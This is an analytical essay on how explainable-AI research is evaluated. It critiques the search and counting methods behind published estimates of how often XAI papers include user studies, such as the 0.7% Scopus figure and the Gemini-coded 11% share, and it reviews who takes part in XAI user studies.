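The objection is much weaker against studies that measure what participants can do than against studies that ask for their opinions. If the radiologists had to predict the classifier's answers for new X-rays, the heatmap that marked the letter would help them and the one that marked the lung would not. Nauta and colleagues' supplement lists 27 papers that asked participants to rate explanations, 12 that asked them to compare explanations, and 24 that used this kind of prediction task. Good performance on the task doesn't prove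 that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system with random words and punctuation showed, but it is harder for an explanation to achieve just by looking reasonable.

An evaluation without participants can still be biased towards plausibility. This risk applies to all 62 papers that compared explanations with an expected answer, which is the most common test of plausibility in the catalogue.

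Researchers who favour user studies reply that a metric needs supporting evidence from people before anyone relies on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold this view, and Miller and colleagues say the research needs more intensive human evaluation to have real-world impact. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* argues that user studies are key to judging XAI methods because XAI exists to meet society's needs, and it criticises the field for relying too much on evaluation without people. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers with user studies, reports that researchers have no consensus on whether user studies are a crucial part of evaluating XAI.

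The reply is more convincing for some properties than for others. A compactness score is based on the assumption that people understand shorter explanations better, which only an experiment with people can confirm. The best length may also differ between radiologists and patients. For correctness, asking participants whether a metric ranks explanations sensibly would only measure how plausible they find the explanations.

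Researchers can check correctness better when they already know the right answer. Nauta and colleagues describe two ways to create such a case. Researchers can apply the explanation method to a model simple enough to read, and compare the explanation with the model's actual reasoning. Or they can build an artificial dataset in which only one feature determines the answer. In one reviewed paper, the researchers generated pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in colour, then checked whether the explanations marked the coloured area. The model might still have learned something unintended, so Nauta and colleagues recommend first verifying that it performs the task almost perfectly.

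Herman, whom they also cite, proposes that developers first make explanations as correct and complete as possible, without trying to simplify them, and then adapt them to what users know and prefer. This would let developers use automatic tests early and save the more expensive experiments for later. But the second step changes the explanation, so the version users see would need a new test of faithfulness as well as a test with people.

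## A keyword search of 18,254 papers: the "fewer than 1%" finding

Nauta and colleagues coded every paper in their sample by hand, which limited them to a few hundred from twelve conferences. Suh and colleagues wanted to cover the whole XAI literature, so they sorted most of it by keyword. They found 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus, a large database of research publications, and read only the 253 that had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. People had evaluated the explanations in 128 of those papers, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

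Researchers and a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory published the paper in April 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, as a "late-breaking work", a short format for early results. In a news article by the laboratory, Suh recalls that they had expected a figure of 40%, or 30% if they were pessimistic. The true figure is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because the search missed many user studies and many of the 18,254 papers have no new explanation method to test.

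### How the two searches worked

The first search collected XAI papers. A paper qualified if its title or abstract contained "XAI", or if a word beginning with "explainab", "understandab", "interpretab" or "transparen" appeared at most one word apart from "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "ML". The terms could appear in either order, so "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" and "AI transparency" all counted. The search excluded non-English papers, papers with "review", "survey" or "overview" in the title, and anything Scopus classifies as a review.

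The second search used the same conditions but also required the title or abstract to contain "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user", followed by "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview" or a word beginning with "experiment", "evaluat" or "validat". As in the first search, one word could stand between the two terms, but now their order mattered. Scopus has separate operators for ordered and unordered searches, as a University of Oulu library guide explains.

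In the laboratory's article, Smith, the librarian on the team, says that a reproducible search is difficult to write because it has to capture the right papers in one attempt, without too many irrelevant ones, whereas someone who only wants to find papers can keep trying different searches until something works. The team spent three months refining its search and published both search strings in full, so anyone can check which papers they would find.

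### From 18,254 papers to 128

| Step | Papers left | Share of all | How the team decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI terms in title or abstract | 18,254 | 100% | First search |
| Human-testing terms as well | 253 | 1.39% | Second search |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% | Reading |
| Human evaluation | 128 | 0.70% | Reading |

The 16 off-topic papers did not present an XAI method. They included reviews of the field, philosophical arguments about explainability and summaries of several papers by one graduate student.

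Suh and colleagues gave each of the other 237 papers a 1 if its authors had tested the explanations with people and a 0 if they hadn't. Miller and colleagues had used the same validation criterion in 2017. Three people with a background in XAI scored each paper and settled disagreements by discussion. Suh and colleagues don't report how often the scorers disagreed.

The 109 papers that scored 0 all mentioned something like human evaluation or human feedback in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues list several reasons for the score. Some authors claimed that their model was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others proposed a framework or a way of evaluating explanations but never tried it on people. In some papers, people contributed only training data. In others, the authors only computed a proxy metric by comparing their explanations with human annotations, such as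 a radiologist's outline.

A few of the models that scored 0 came from teams that had worked with domain experts during development. Suh and colleagues still wanted a test of whether experts understood the finished models. They cite earlier research by Siu, one of the four authors, in which experts vastly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped create.

### What the 128 evaluations looked like

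A paper needed very little to score 1. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many papers didn't disclose the participants' expertise, education or relationship to the authors, so readers can't rule out that the participants were colleagues inclined to judge the work favorably.

Many papers used college students as participants, even for systems meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Others recruited domain experts, but only two or three. In many evaluations, participants only had to say whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, or to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

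Apart from the missing participant numbers, these observations are impressions. Suh and colleagues write "many" and "a number of", and leave counting the experts and students to future work. The 128 papers therefore can't be divided into human-grounded and application-grounded evaluations, and the 0.7% includes everything from asking a few students a yes-or-no question to running a proper experiment with doctors.

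### User studies that the search missed

The second search has a surprising gap. Its list of words doesn't include "study" or "participants", although "user study" is probably the most common name for this kind of evaluation. The following made-up phrases show what the search would do if each were the only mention of people in an abstract:

| Phrase in the abstract | Found? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
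| "a user evaluation with 30 radiologists" | Yes | "user" comes just before "evaluation" |
| "a user study with 30 radiologists" | No | "study" is not on the list |
| "30 participants predicted the classifier's answers" | No | "participants" is not on the list |
| "an evaluation with 30 users" | No | The words are in the wrong order |
| "we interviewed 12 doctors" | No | "doctors" is not on the list |
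| "a model trained on human feedback" | Yes | "human" comes just before "feedback", though nobody tested an explanation |

For example, the abstract of *Position*, the 2025 paper that calls for better user studies in XAI, mentions user studies six times, but the second search would still miss it. The search covers only titles and abstracts, so it would also miss a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. According to Scopus's help page, *How can I best use the Advanced search?*, the field code the team chose also leaves out keywords.

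Suh and colleagues read none of the 18,001 papers that the second search didn't return, but they counted all of them as having no human evaluation when they calculated the 0.7%. They also write that for every 1,000 XAI papers that don't explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide evidence from people. They had no data on such papers, since all 128 evaluations come from papers that do mention humans. The laboratory's article misstates this further as a finding about "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", a group that the team never examined.

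The "fewer than 1%" finding would be false if the search missed as few as 55 papers with a human evaluation, or about one in 330 of the unread papers. Those 55 would bring the total to about 183, which is 1% of 18,254.

Other searches suggest that the number of missed studies is well above 55. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and arXiv (a preprint server) for XAI user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. They looked for XAI terms combined with words such as "user", "audience" or "user study" in the title, abstract or keywords, then read the titles and abstracts of 1,988 papers to remove irrelevant ones. They kept 220 papers, even though they excluded studies with five participants or fewer, which Suh and colleagues accepted. Of the 220, 130 were published in 2020 and 2021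 alone, more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found for the whole decade.

At least 92 of the 220 can't be among the 128. Some of these wouldn't have counted for Suh and colleagues, because Peters and Carman included any study of how people perceive AI explanations, whether or not it tested a proposed method. A few may also lie outside the 18,254. But the number is exactly 92 only if all 128 papers were published by July 2022 and Peters and Carman found every one, which is very unlikely given how quickly the number of user studies was growing. *Position* analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies.

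A narrower search also suggests that the Scopus count is too low. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of user studies, searched five recent years of nine conferences for papers with one keyword related to XAI and one related to user studies. More than a hundred papers matched. The Scopus search found only about two and a half times as many, though it covered the whole database over a longer period.

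### Papers with no new method to test

The percentage's denominator is also uncertain, because Suh and colleagues never checked by hand what the 18,254 papers were. The first search selected papers that use certain phrases, so it can include papers that don't introduce an explanation method. For example, a materials scientist might train a model to predict the strength of alloys, run SHAP to see which ingredients matter most, and describe the work as "explainable machine learning". A legal scholar might write about "AI transparency" in European law.

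The search removed only two Scopus document types, reviews and conference reviews, so editorials, letters and corrections stayed in unless another condition excluded them. Suh and colleagues say they also left out workshop papers, but nothing in the published search string would exclude them.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Some scientists use explanations to discover how a physical or biological system works, and other experts can check the discovery directly, so an experiment on how well people understand the explanation is probably unnecessary. Suh and colleagues suppose these cases are a small minority, but they give no count. They also tried to correct for off-topic papers. About 6% of the 253 papers were off topic, and removing 6% from the 18,254 still gives a share of roughly 0.7%. But off-topic papers are probably much more common among the papers that nobody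 read, because a legal article on transparency, for example, has little reason to mention a "user evaluation".

Whether the denominator should include papers that apply existing tools depends on what the percentage is meant to measure. Mainali and Weber (2023) argue in *What's meant by explainable model* that these papers need evaluation too. Explanations are specific to an application, and techniques like SHAP vary a lot in how well they perform, so a good result on one problem doesn't show that the explanations will be good on another. On this view, the materials scientist should test the SHAP output, though not necessarily with people. A percentage that includes such papers could measure how much of the literature on "explainable" models reports any testing with people. It can't show how often the inventors of new methods test them, which is what Nauta and colleagues measured, so their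 22% and this 0.7% measure different things.

The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, because adding missed user studies to the 128 or removing papers without a method from the 18,254 would raise it. The bound applies only to papers found by the first search, which excluded articles that use the phrase "interpretable neural networks" but never mention explainable AI. It is also not a lower bound for real-task evaluation, because the 128 may include very little of it.

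### What the 54% measures

Of the 237 on-topic papers the team read, 128 (54%) had a human evaluation, a much higher share than the "fewer than 1%" finding. Suh and colleagues present the 54% as the share of papers claiming human explainability that back up the claim, and conclude that nearly half of such papers never test it.

But the second search selected papers by phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", not by what they claimed. Authors mostly use these phrases when they have run a user evaluation or collected feedback. The search would miss a paper whose abstract makes a strong claim about people, such as promising "explanations that any doctor can understand", but doesn't mention testing. The 54% is therefore closer to a measure of the search's precision, which is how often a paper with one of these phrases turns out to contain a human evaluation. The 0.7% depends on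 the search's recall, the share of all existing user studies that it found, which can't be inferred from its precision.

The same problem affects a smaller result from Suh and colleagues, who report that 11 of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues' call for more testing with people, and that only 6 of those 11 had a human evaluation. They take this as a sign that even researchers who point to the need for such tests don't run them. Eleven papers are too few to support that, and the search had already selected them for their wording.

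### Small inconsistencies

The discussion section gives 128 out of 237 as 56%, but it is 54%. The team reports 13,839 published papers and 4,394 preprints, which add up to 18,233, 21 fewer than the stated total of 18,254. The results are meant to cover the last decade, but the published search has no date limit. The laboratory's article reports 126 validated papers, while the paper reports 128.

None of this changes the 0.7%. According to its help page *What are preprints?*, Scopus doesn't link preprints to the final versions of the same articles, so some works are probably counted twice in the 18,254. That would also leave the share roughly the same, because user studies would appear twice about as often as other papers.

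### Would a tenfold error matter?

Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection that their search was too narrow. They reply that even if it undercounted by a factor of ten, only 7% of the papers would have tested with humans.

This is a fair defence of their main argument. They think a claim of explainability needs evidence from people, much as a drug company needs clinical trials however promising the biology looks. A literature in which 93% of papers lack such evidence would still fall far short of that standard. They also answer researchers who object that participants are biased or unrepresentative by pointing out that the standard datasets those researchers use to measure accuracy have the same problems.

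The reply is much weaker as a defence of the number. Its factor of ten is only an illustration, since the team never measured how many user studies the search had missed. It also allows only for missed studies, and not for counting papers that introduce no method. Suppose the search found one user study in ten, as the team grants for the sake of argument, and that only a third of the 18,254 papers introduce a method, including all those with user studies. Then 1,280 of about 6,085 method papers would have a user study, or 21%, almost the same as Nauta and colleagues' 22%. The one-third is invented, and the real share could be higher or lower, but the paper contains no evidence against either error being this large.

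The result was also less than a fortieth of the authors' pessimistic guess and about a thirtieth of the figure they cite from Nauta and colleagues. A gap that large was a good reason to test the search before publishing the percentage, for example by running it on papers already known to contain user studies. Peters and Carman have put their list of 220 such papers online, and the fraction that the second search finds would be a rough estimate of its recall.

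Suh and colleagues call their paper a "prequel" and plan to refine the search, separate the different types of XAI research and rework the 0-or-1 score, since a bad evaluation currently counts as much as a good one. No extended version seems to have appeared by October 2026. The most useful addition would be a random sample of the 18,001 unread papers. If a sample of 300 contained no human evaluations, the share among the unread papers would very likely be below 1%, and the "fewer than 1%" finding would be roughly right. If 20 of the 300 papers contained one, the search would have missed about 1,200 papers.

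## Papers read by a language model: 617 papers from machine-learning conferences

Suh and colleagues read almost none of their papers. A language model can read every paper in a large sample, though it may misread some of them. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (ICML 2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Semenova and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three of the main machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. By the model's count, 77% of the papers propose a new method and 11% include a user study, about half the share Nauta and colleagues found by hand. But the researchers checked the model's answers so lightly that the true share with a user study could be well above or below 11%.

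### How the model coded the papers

The idea for the survey came from a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on practical uses of XAI. Srinivas (2026), one of its organisers, recalls in a blog post, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that surprisingly few people submitted papers about applications. He and his colleagues came to think the whole field had the same problem, and the survey was a way to document it.

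The survey first kept papers with "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable" in the abstract. A language model then judged whether each paper primarily claimed to study the explainability of machine-learning models. The word list omits "explain" and "explanation", so the first step would exclude a paper whose abstract offers "faithful explanations of image classifiers" unless the abstract also used one of the four words.

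Beyond that, the only criterion for counting a paper as XAI, as Srinivas points out, was that its authors presented it as XAI. The sample therefore includes papers that only analyse existing methods, which Nauta and colleagues removed from their own sample before calculating their shares. About half of the papers are mainly about models that are interpretable by design, even though Moshkovitz and colleagues otherwise reserve "XAI" for methods that explain a model after training.

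All 20 questions ask what a paper claims. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't believe that current language models can judge whether an evaluation tests faithfulness, but they think a model can tell whether the paper says it does. This makes the coding easier but the results less informative. For example, when a paper presented a fidelity test as evidence of faithfulness, Nauta and colleagues coded the test as completeness, whereas Gemini should code it as a faithfulness test because the paper calls it one.

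The question about people was whether the authors claim "a user study with real humans" to evaluate the benefits of explanations. It didn't cover the participants or their task, so the 11% can't be divided into human-grounded and application-grounded evaluations.

### What the answers were

Moshkovitz and colleagues also ran the questions on papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), to see whether the pattern was specific to machine-learning conferences:

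| What the authors claim | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| A concrete downstream impact | 76% | 85% | 86% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| A faithfulness experiment | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| A mathematical definition of explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
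| A user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| A simulated user study | 4% | 8% | 14% |

A simulated user study replaces the participants with something else, such as the second model that Chen and Talwalkar propose.

The first column averages six conference editions. The paper gives only percentages for each edition, but they have enough decimals to suggest how many papers lie behind them. For example, the user-study share for ICML 2023 is 0.1053, which is 4 divided by 38, and nearly all the other answers for that edition also fit 38 papers. The numbers in brackets below are inferred in this way:

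| Conference | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2023: 11.4% (13 of 114) | 2024: 11.1% (14 of 126) |
| ICML | 2023: 10.5% (4 of 38) | 2024: 8.6% (7 of 81) |
| ICLR | 2024: 10.9% (10 of 92) | 2025: 11.0% (18 of 163) |

The inferred numbers add up to 614 papers, close to the stated 617, and 66 of them have a user study. The share with a user study was 11.1% across the three earlier editions and 10.5% across the three later ones. The number of user studies grew from 27 to 39, but the number of XAI papers grew about as fast.

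Moshkovitz and colleagues call the results "remarkably stable" across conferences. This suggests that no single conference distorts the average, but it doesn't show that the coding is accurate, because a model that made the same mistakes at every conference would also produce stable results.

The higher shares of papers with user studies at CVPR and ACL are uncertain because they seem to come from fewer papers than reported. Moshkovitz and colleagues report analysing 79 papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but the percentages don't match these totals. The CVPR share is 0.192, while 15 papers out of 79 would be 0.190 and 16 would be 0.203. Almost all the CVPR answers fit a total of 26 papers, and almost all the ACL answers fit 56. If so, the shares represent 5 CVPR papers and 11 ACL papers with user studies, with 95% confidence intervals of about 9% to 38% for CVPR and 11% to 32% for ACL. The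 answers to the first two questions, on what kind of model the papers study, fit somewhat larger totals, so some papers may have been dropped after those questions.

The difference from the main sample could still be real, because research on images and text may be better suited to experiments with people. The survey didn't cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where Moshkovitz and colleagues say user studies are more common.

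### Twenty-five answers checked by hand

To estimate the model's accuracy, the researchers picked 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random, answered each question by hand, and compared their answers with Gemini's. The answers matched for 22 of the 25 pairs (88%).

There are so few pairs that the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 70% to 96%.

An agreement of 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because on many questions one answer is much more common than the other. Hardly any of the papers concern speech recognition, for instance, so "no" is almost always correct there. If Gemini's overall shares are roughly right, always giving the more common answer to each question would be correct about 78% of the time. That figure lies inside the confidence interval, so although Gemini probably did much better, 25 pairs are too few to show it. On the user-study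 question, answering "no" every time would give 89% agreement but miss every user study.

The check is even weaker evidence of how accurate the answers about user studies are. With 20 questions and 25 pairs, only one or two pairs would be expected to concern user studies, and there is a 28% chance that none did. There is only about a 13% chance that the check included any user-study answer for a paper that actually had a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report which questions the three disagreements came from.

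### What coding errors could do to the 11%

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, here the share of papers with a user study that the model codes "yes". Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test clears, here the share of papers without a user study that it codes "no". The observed share combines correct detections and false alarms:

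observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When a condition is rare, false positives can make up much of the total number of positive results. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% lowers the estimated share of women with HIV to 2.4%.

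Suppose that Gemini was right 88% of the time on the user-study question, both for papers with a user study and for papers without one. The correction then gives (0.11 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.88 − 1), or about −1%, which is impossible for a share. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed share. If the model wrongly coded "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would be expected to report 12% even if none of the papers had one.

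The error rate for this question must therefore differ from the overall 12%, at least for papers without a user study. The true share depends heavily on how it differs:

| Real user studies missed | False alarms among other papers | True share behind an observed 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 22% |
| 12% | 1% | 11.5% |
| 12% | 5% | 7.2% |
| 12% | 10% | 1.3% |

False alarms distort the measured share more than missed studies do, because they can occur in about nine in ten papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw shares from an imperfect model tend to be too high when the true share is low, and too low when it is high.

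The worst rows of the table are unlikely. Gemini was probably more accurate on this question than on most, because an experiment with participants is easier to recognise than, say, a paper that is "primarily" about theory. But it may have coded "yes" when people only labelled training data or rated the quality of generated images. It may also have missed user studies in appendices, and the paper doesn't specify whether Gemini received the appendices. A true share between 7% and 15% seems plausible, but that is a guess based on the nature of the task, since nobody has measured the errors.

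### What a better check would involve

Other researchers who use language models to classify text have measured both how often the model misses true cases and how often it flags false ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers used these rates to correct its counts over 65,704 pairs.

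This correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. In the HIV example, the specificity was estimated from only 32 women without the virus, which is the main reason the estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error rates also have to apply to the material being corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for groups in which the coder errs at different rates can bias the comparison and even reverse its direction. For instance, CVPR papers might cause more false alarms than ICML papers if more of them use human raters to judge images. Correcting both with the same error rates would then leave a spurious difference between the two conferences.

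The closest comparison comes from research on text generation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) screened 9,172 papers from language-processing conferences for human evaluation, meaning that people judged a model's output. Three language models classified each paper, and the majority label was used. The researchers then read 50 relevant papers that the models had rejected for lacking a human evaluation, and found that 3 did contain one. This 6% is the share of these rejections that were wrong, although the researchers call it the false negative rate. Applied to all 1,729 such rejections, it implies about 100 missed human evaluations, compared with 1,891 that the models found. The false negative rate would then be about 5%, if the accepted papers were coded correctly.

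This suggests that language models can find human evaluations quite reliably. It doesn't validate the 11%, because Moshkovitz and colleagues used a different model without a vote and asked a narrower question. For example, having people rate a generated summary is a human evaluation but not a user study of explanations.

People also make errors when they code papers by hand. Mei and colleagues trained three students for three weeks to code details of human evaluations. On yes-or-no questions, the students matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. The 81% can't be compared directly with Gemini's 88% because the questions were different.

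Someone could reduce the uncertainty about the 11% with less reading than Nauta and colleagues did. They could read the 66 or so papers that Gemini coded "yes" and discard any without a user study, then read a random 100 of the roughly 550 coded "no". If none of those 100 had a user study, probably no more than about 3% of the "no" papers, or about 16 in total, would have one.

### Another survey of interpretability papers

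By October 2026, only one other survey seems to have used a language model to code XAI papers, and it doesn't count user studies. That survey is a pilot study in the appendix of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), and it covers 186 claims from 50 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the wording of each claim with the kind of evidence behind it. It coded 53.5% of the claims as using language that could be read as stronger than the method supported. For example, researchers might write that a model "encodes" a concept when they had only shown a correlation.

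The researchers tested the coding more thoroughly than Moshkovitz and colleagues did. They compared 43 of the claims with the original papers, and 84% of the entries needed no correction. They also had seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, classify all the claims independently. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was a modest 0.66 for the type of evidence and 0.56 for the strength of the claim. The researchers note that even high agreement wouldn't prove the coding correct, because the models learned from much of the same literature and could share its biases.

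They also recalculated the main result under a more lenient rule, which did not count conventional phrases such as "the circuit" because these may be only a naming habit. The result fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. Moshkovitz and colleagues report no comparable test of how their results depend on the wording of the questions.

### Claims of impact without a user study

The largest contrast in the survey is that 76% of the papers claim a concrete downstream impact, while 11% claim a user study. At least 65% of the papers therefore claim an impact without claiming a user study.

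Random coding errors are unlikely to explain this gap. If the model had been wrong 5% of the time in each direction on both questions, the corrected shares would be further apart, at 79% and 7%.

The two answers are compatible because the impact question counts work that doesn't need participants. Its examples are debugging a model, improving its performance and identifying spurious correlations. Suppose the developers of the chest X-ray classifier notice that the heatmaps mark the letter in the corner. They cover the letter, retrain the classifier and find that it works better at another hospital. This shows that the heatmaps helped them improve the classifier, but not that a developer who didn't invent the method could have found the fault, or that the heatmaps would help a radiologist read an X-ray.

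The 76% also shouldn't be read as the share of papers with a real application. The question was about impact demonstrated by experiments, but in the paper's summary these are papers that "demonstrate or discuss" an impact, which is a lower standard. Srinivas writes that very few of the accepted papers think about applications. That is hard to reconcile with 76% unless he means the use of explanations in people's actual work, which none of the 20 questions measured.

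### Research on the inside of models

Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize XAI methods that are meant to be useful to particular people. They don't think every XAI paper needs a user study, and they largely exempt research on model internals that aims at a scientific understanding of deep learning.

For some of that research, a user study would be the wrong test. Suppose researchers claim that a language model internally represents whether a sentence is true. They might train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the truth of a sentence from the numbers that the model computes while processing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. To find out whether it does, the researchers have to change the relevant numbers and see whether the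 model's output changes. A user study would measure only how plausible participants find the claim.

But the exemption doesn't cover papers on model internals that claim their method helps people understand or repair a model, because that is a claim about people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends interventions on the model for some methods, but also describes tests with participants. One is a version of forward simulation with explanations of the model's components. In another, participants use explanations to propose fixes for the model's errors, and the researchers measure how often the fixes work.

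None of the 20 questions identifies the exempt papers, but the answers allow a rough calculation. Gemini coded about 133 of the 614 papers as mainly about mechanistic interpretability. If all of these were exempt and none had a user study, the share of the remaining papers with one would be 66 of 481, or 14%. Some papers on concept-based explanations, which relate a model's internal features to ideas that people recognise, might also be exempt, but many of those methods are meant for users.

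Mechanistic interpretability's share of XAI papers also rose between the two editions of each conference, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. If none of these mechanistic papers had a user study, as assumed earlier, the share of the other XAI papers with one was 13% in the earlier editions and 14% in the later ones, so the growth in mechanistic work hid little increase in user studies elsewhere.

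## Reviews of user studies: how real are the users and the tasks?

The surveys covered so far mostly recorded whether a paper had a user study, which is not enough to judge how much its authors could learn from it. Other researchers have reviewed only papers with user studies, and examined who took part, what the participants did and what the authors compared the explanations with.

The largest collection is the 607 papers that Pičulin, Petek, Ograjenšek and Štrumbelj analysed for *Position*, their ICML 2025 paper calling for better user studies. They report six common weaknesses: studies that other researchers can't reproduce, no discussion of limitations, no baseline, no placebo explanations (uninformative ones that serve as a control), participants who differ from real users, and a setting that differs from the real application. They conclude that current user studies are harming the field's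 progress.

Smaller reviews give more detail on the individual weaknesses. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) classifies the participants and measures in 65 papers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues) similarly classifies 97 papers and also records what the studies found. The other two reviews in the table were mentioned earlier for their search methods.

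| Review | Sample | Sources | Main things coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Carman | 220 papers, 2012 to July 2022 | Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv | Sample size, type of participant, breadth of the conclusions |
| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers over five years | Nine conferences on human-computer interaction and AI | Study design, measures, effects of explanations |
| *How explainable AI affects human performance* | 68 studies in 52 publications, 2016 to 2024 | Several databases, heatmaps only | Type of study, task, outcome |
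| Mangold and colleagues | 65 papers, 2016 to 2023 | ACM and IEEE databases | Type of participant, type of explanation, measures |

### Expert opinions, lay experiments and real-task tests

In an expert opinion study, domain experts say what they think of an explanation. For example, Mangold and colleagues include a study that interviewed biologists to assess their trust in a system. Biologists know what an explanation in their field needs to contain, and an interview can bring up problems the developers never considered. But it can't establish whether the explanations would make the biologists' work more accurate.

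A lay experiment is a human-grounded evaluation that compares people's performance under different conditions. One of the largest in Rong and colleagues' sample is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who divided 1,250 participants among five conditions. Participants understood a transparent model better than an opaque one, but those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its wrong predictions. Interviews would probably have missed this, because participants don't know which errors they overlooked.

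Doshi-Velez and Kim call a test on a real task application-grounded evaluation. In another study in the same sample, people played chess with the help of an AI system, and the researchers measured how often they won and how good their moves were. Explanations that drew on knowledge of chess improved their performance. Ordinary players are the intended users of a chess assistant, and the researchers could measure the real outcome directly because the players wanted to win.

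### Who took part

Of the 65 papers that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, 31 studied only lay users, 18 only domain experts, and 13 both. The review doesn't explain the missing three. At least 31 papers, or 48%, therefore included experts. That is about twice the share that Nauta and colleagues found at their twelve conferences, where 23% of user studies included experts.

The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but the definition of an expert probably explains some of it. Mangold and colleagues counted people as domain experts if the researchers had selected them for their expertise or if they had demonstrated it in a survey. Their examples include doctors, nurses and video game players. Only 8 of the 65 papers concern healthcare, so doctors are unlikely to account for most of the 48%.

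They also classified participants by their knowledge of AI. In 56 papers, all the participants were AI novices. Four papers had only data experts, who use machine learning for analysis or research, and five had both. No paper had AI experts, who design the algorithms. This gap is strange because, as Mangold and colleagues observe, the field's best-known techniques, such as LIME, mainly suit developers. Their search may have contributed to the gap, because it required a phrase such as "user experience" or "usability testing", which a paper testing a debugging tool with programmers might not contain.

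When researchers do recruit professionals, they usually get very few. Rong and colleagues mention one study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists, and cite an analysis of 73 sources on expertise, most of which had five or perhaps ten experts. Suppose all five radiologists in a study said a heatmap was useful. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all radiologists who agree would run from about 48% to 100%.

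In about 30% of the studies in the review, researchers partly compensate by having every participant try every condition, a within-subjects design. If each radiologist reads some X-rays with heatmaps and some without, differences in skill between radiologists affect both conditions equally, so a smaller sample is enough. But people improve with practice or get tired, so the researchers have to vary the order of the conditions. Just over 55% of the studies put each participant in only one condition, and the remaining 15% or so combine the two designs.

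Some of the studies suggest that lay people are not an adequate replacement for experts, because the two groups respond differently to explanations. In one by Paleja and colleagues, explanations improved novices' performance but reduced experts'. Feng and Boyd-Graber found that both groups benefited, but from different kinds of explanation. A method that performs best in an experiment with lay people could therefore be the wrong choice for experts.

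Poor descriptions of participants make all of these counts less certain. Peters and Carman classified participants as lay users when a paper described them only as students or as people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. This is a sensible default, but some of those students may have studied computer science. Earlier research has repeatedly found that people with a technical background respond differently to explanations, and Peters and Carman found that some researchers drew broad conclusions without asking participants about their background.

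### How close the tasks were to real use

*Position* describes most user studies as having low fidelity to the real application. This matters only if realism changes the results, as it seems to have done in two studies that Rong and colleagues describe. Colley and colleagues found that explanations for self-driving cars increased people's trust when the study used a simulation, but not when it used footage of real traffic. Buçinca and colleagues found that the explanations people prefer in a simulated task may differ from those they prefer in a real application. Rong and colleagues warn that even slight differences between a simplified task and the final application may invalidate the findings. Two studies are weak evidence for such a general warning, but they show that researchers can't assume results from a simplified task will hold in the real application.

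A simplified task can also be harder than the real one. For instance, critics consider forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, unrealistically difficult for images. A radiologist never has to predict a classifier's output for the next X-ray, and might find a heatmap useful even if they couldn't. Some researchers have therefore switched to other tests of understanding, such as asking participants which features the model uses or having them change an input until the model's output changes.

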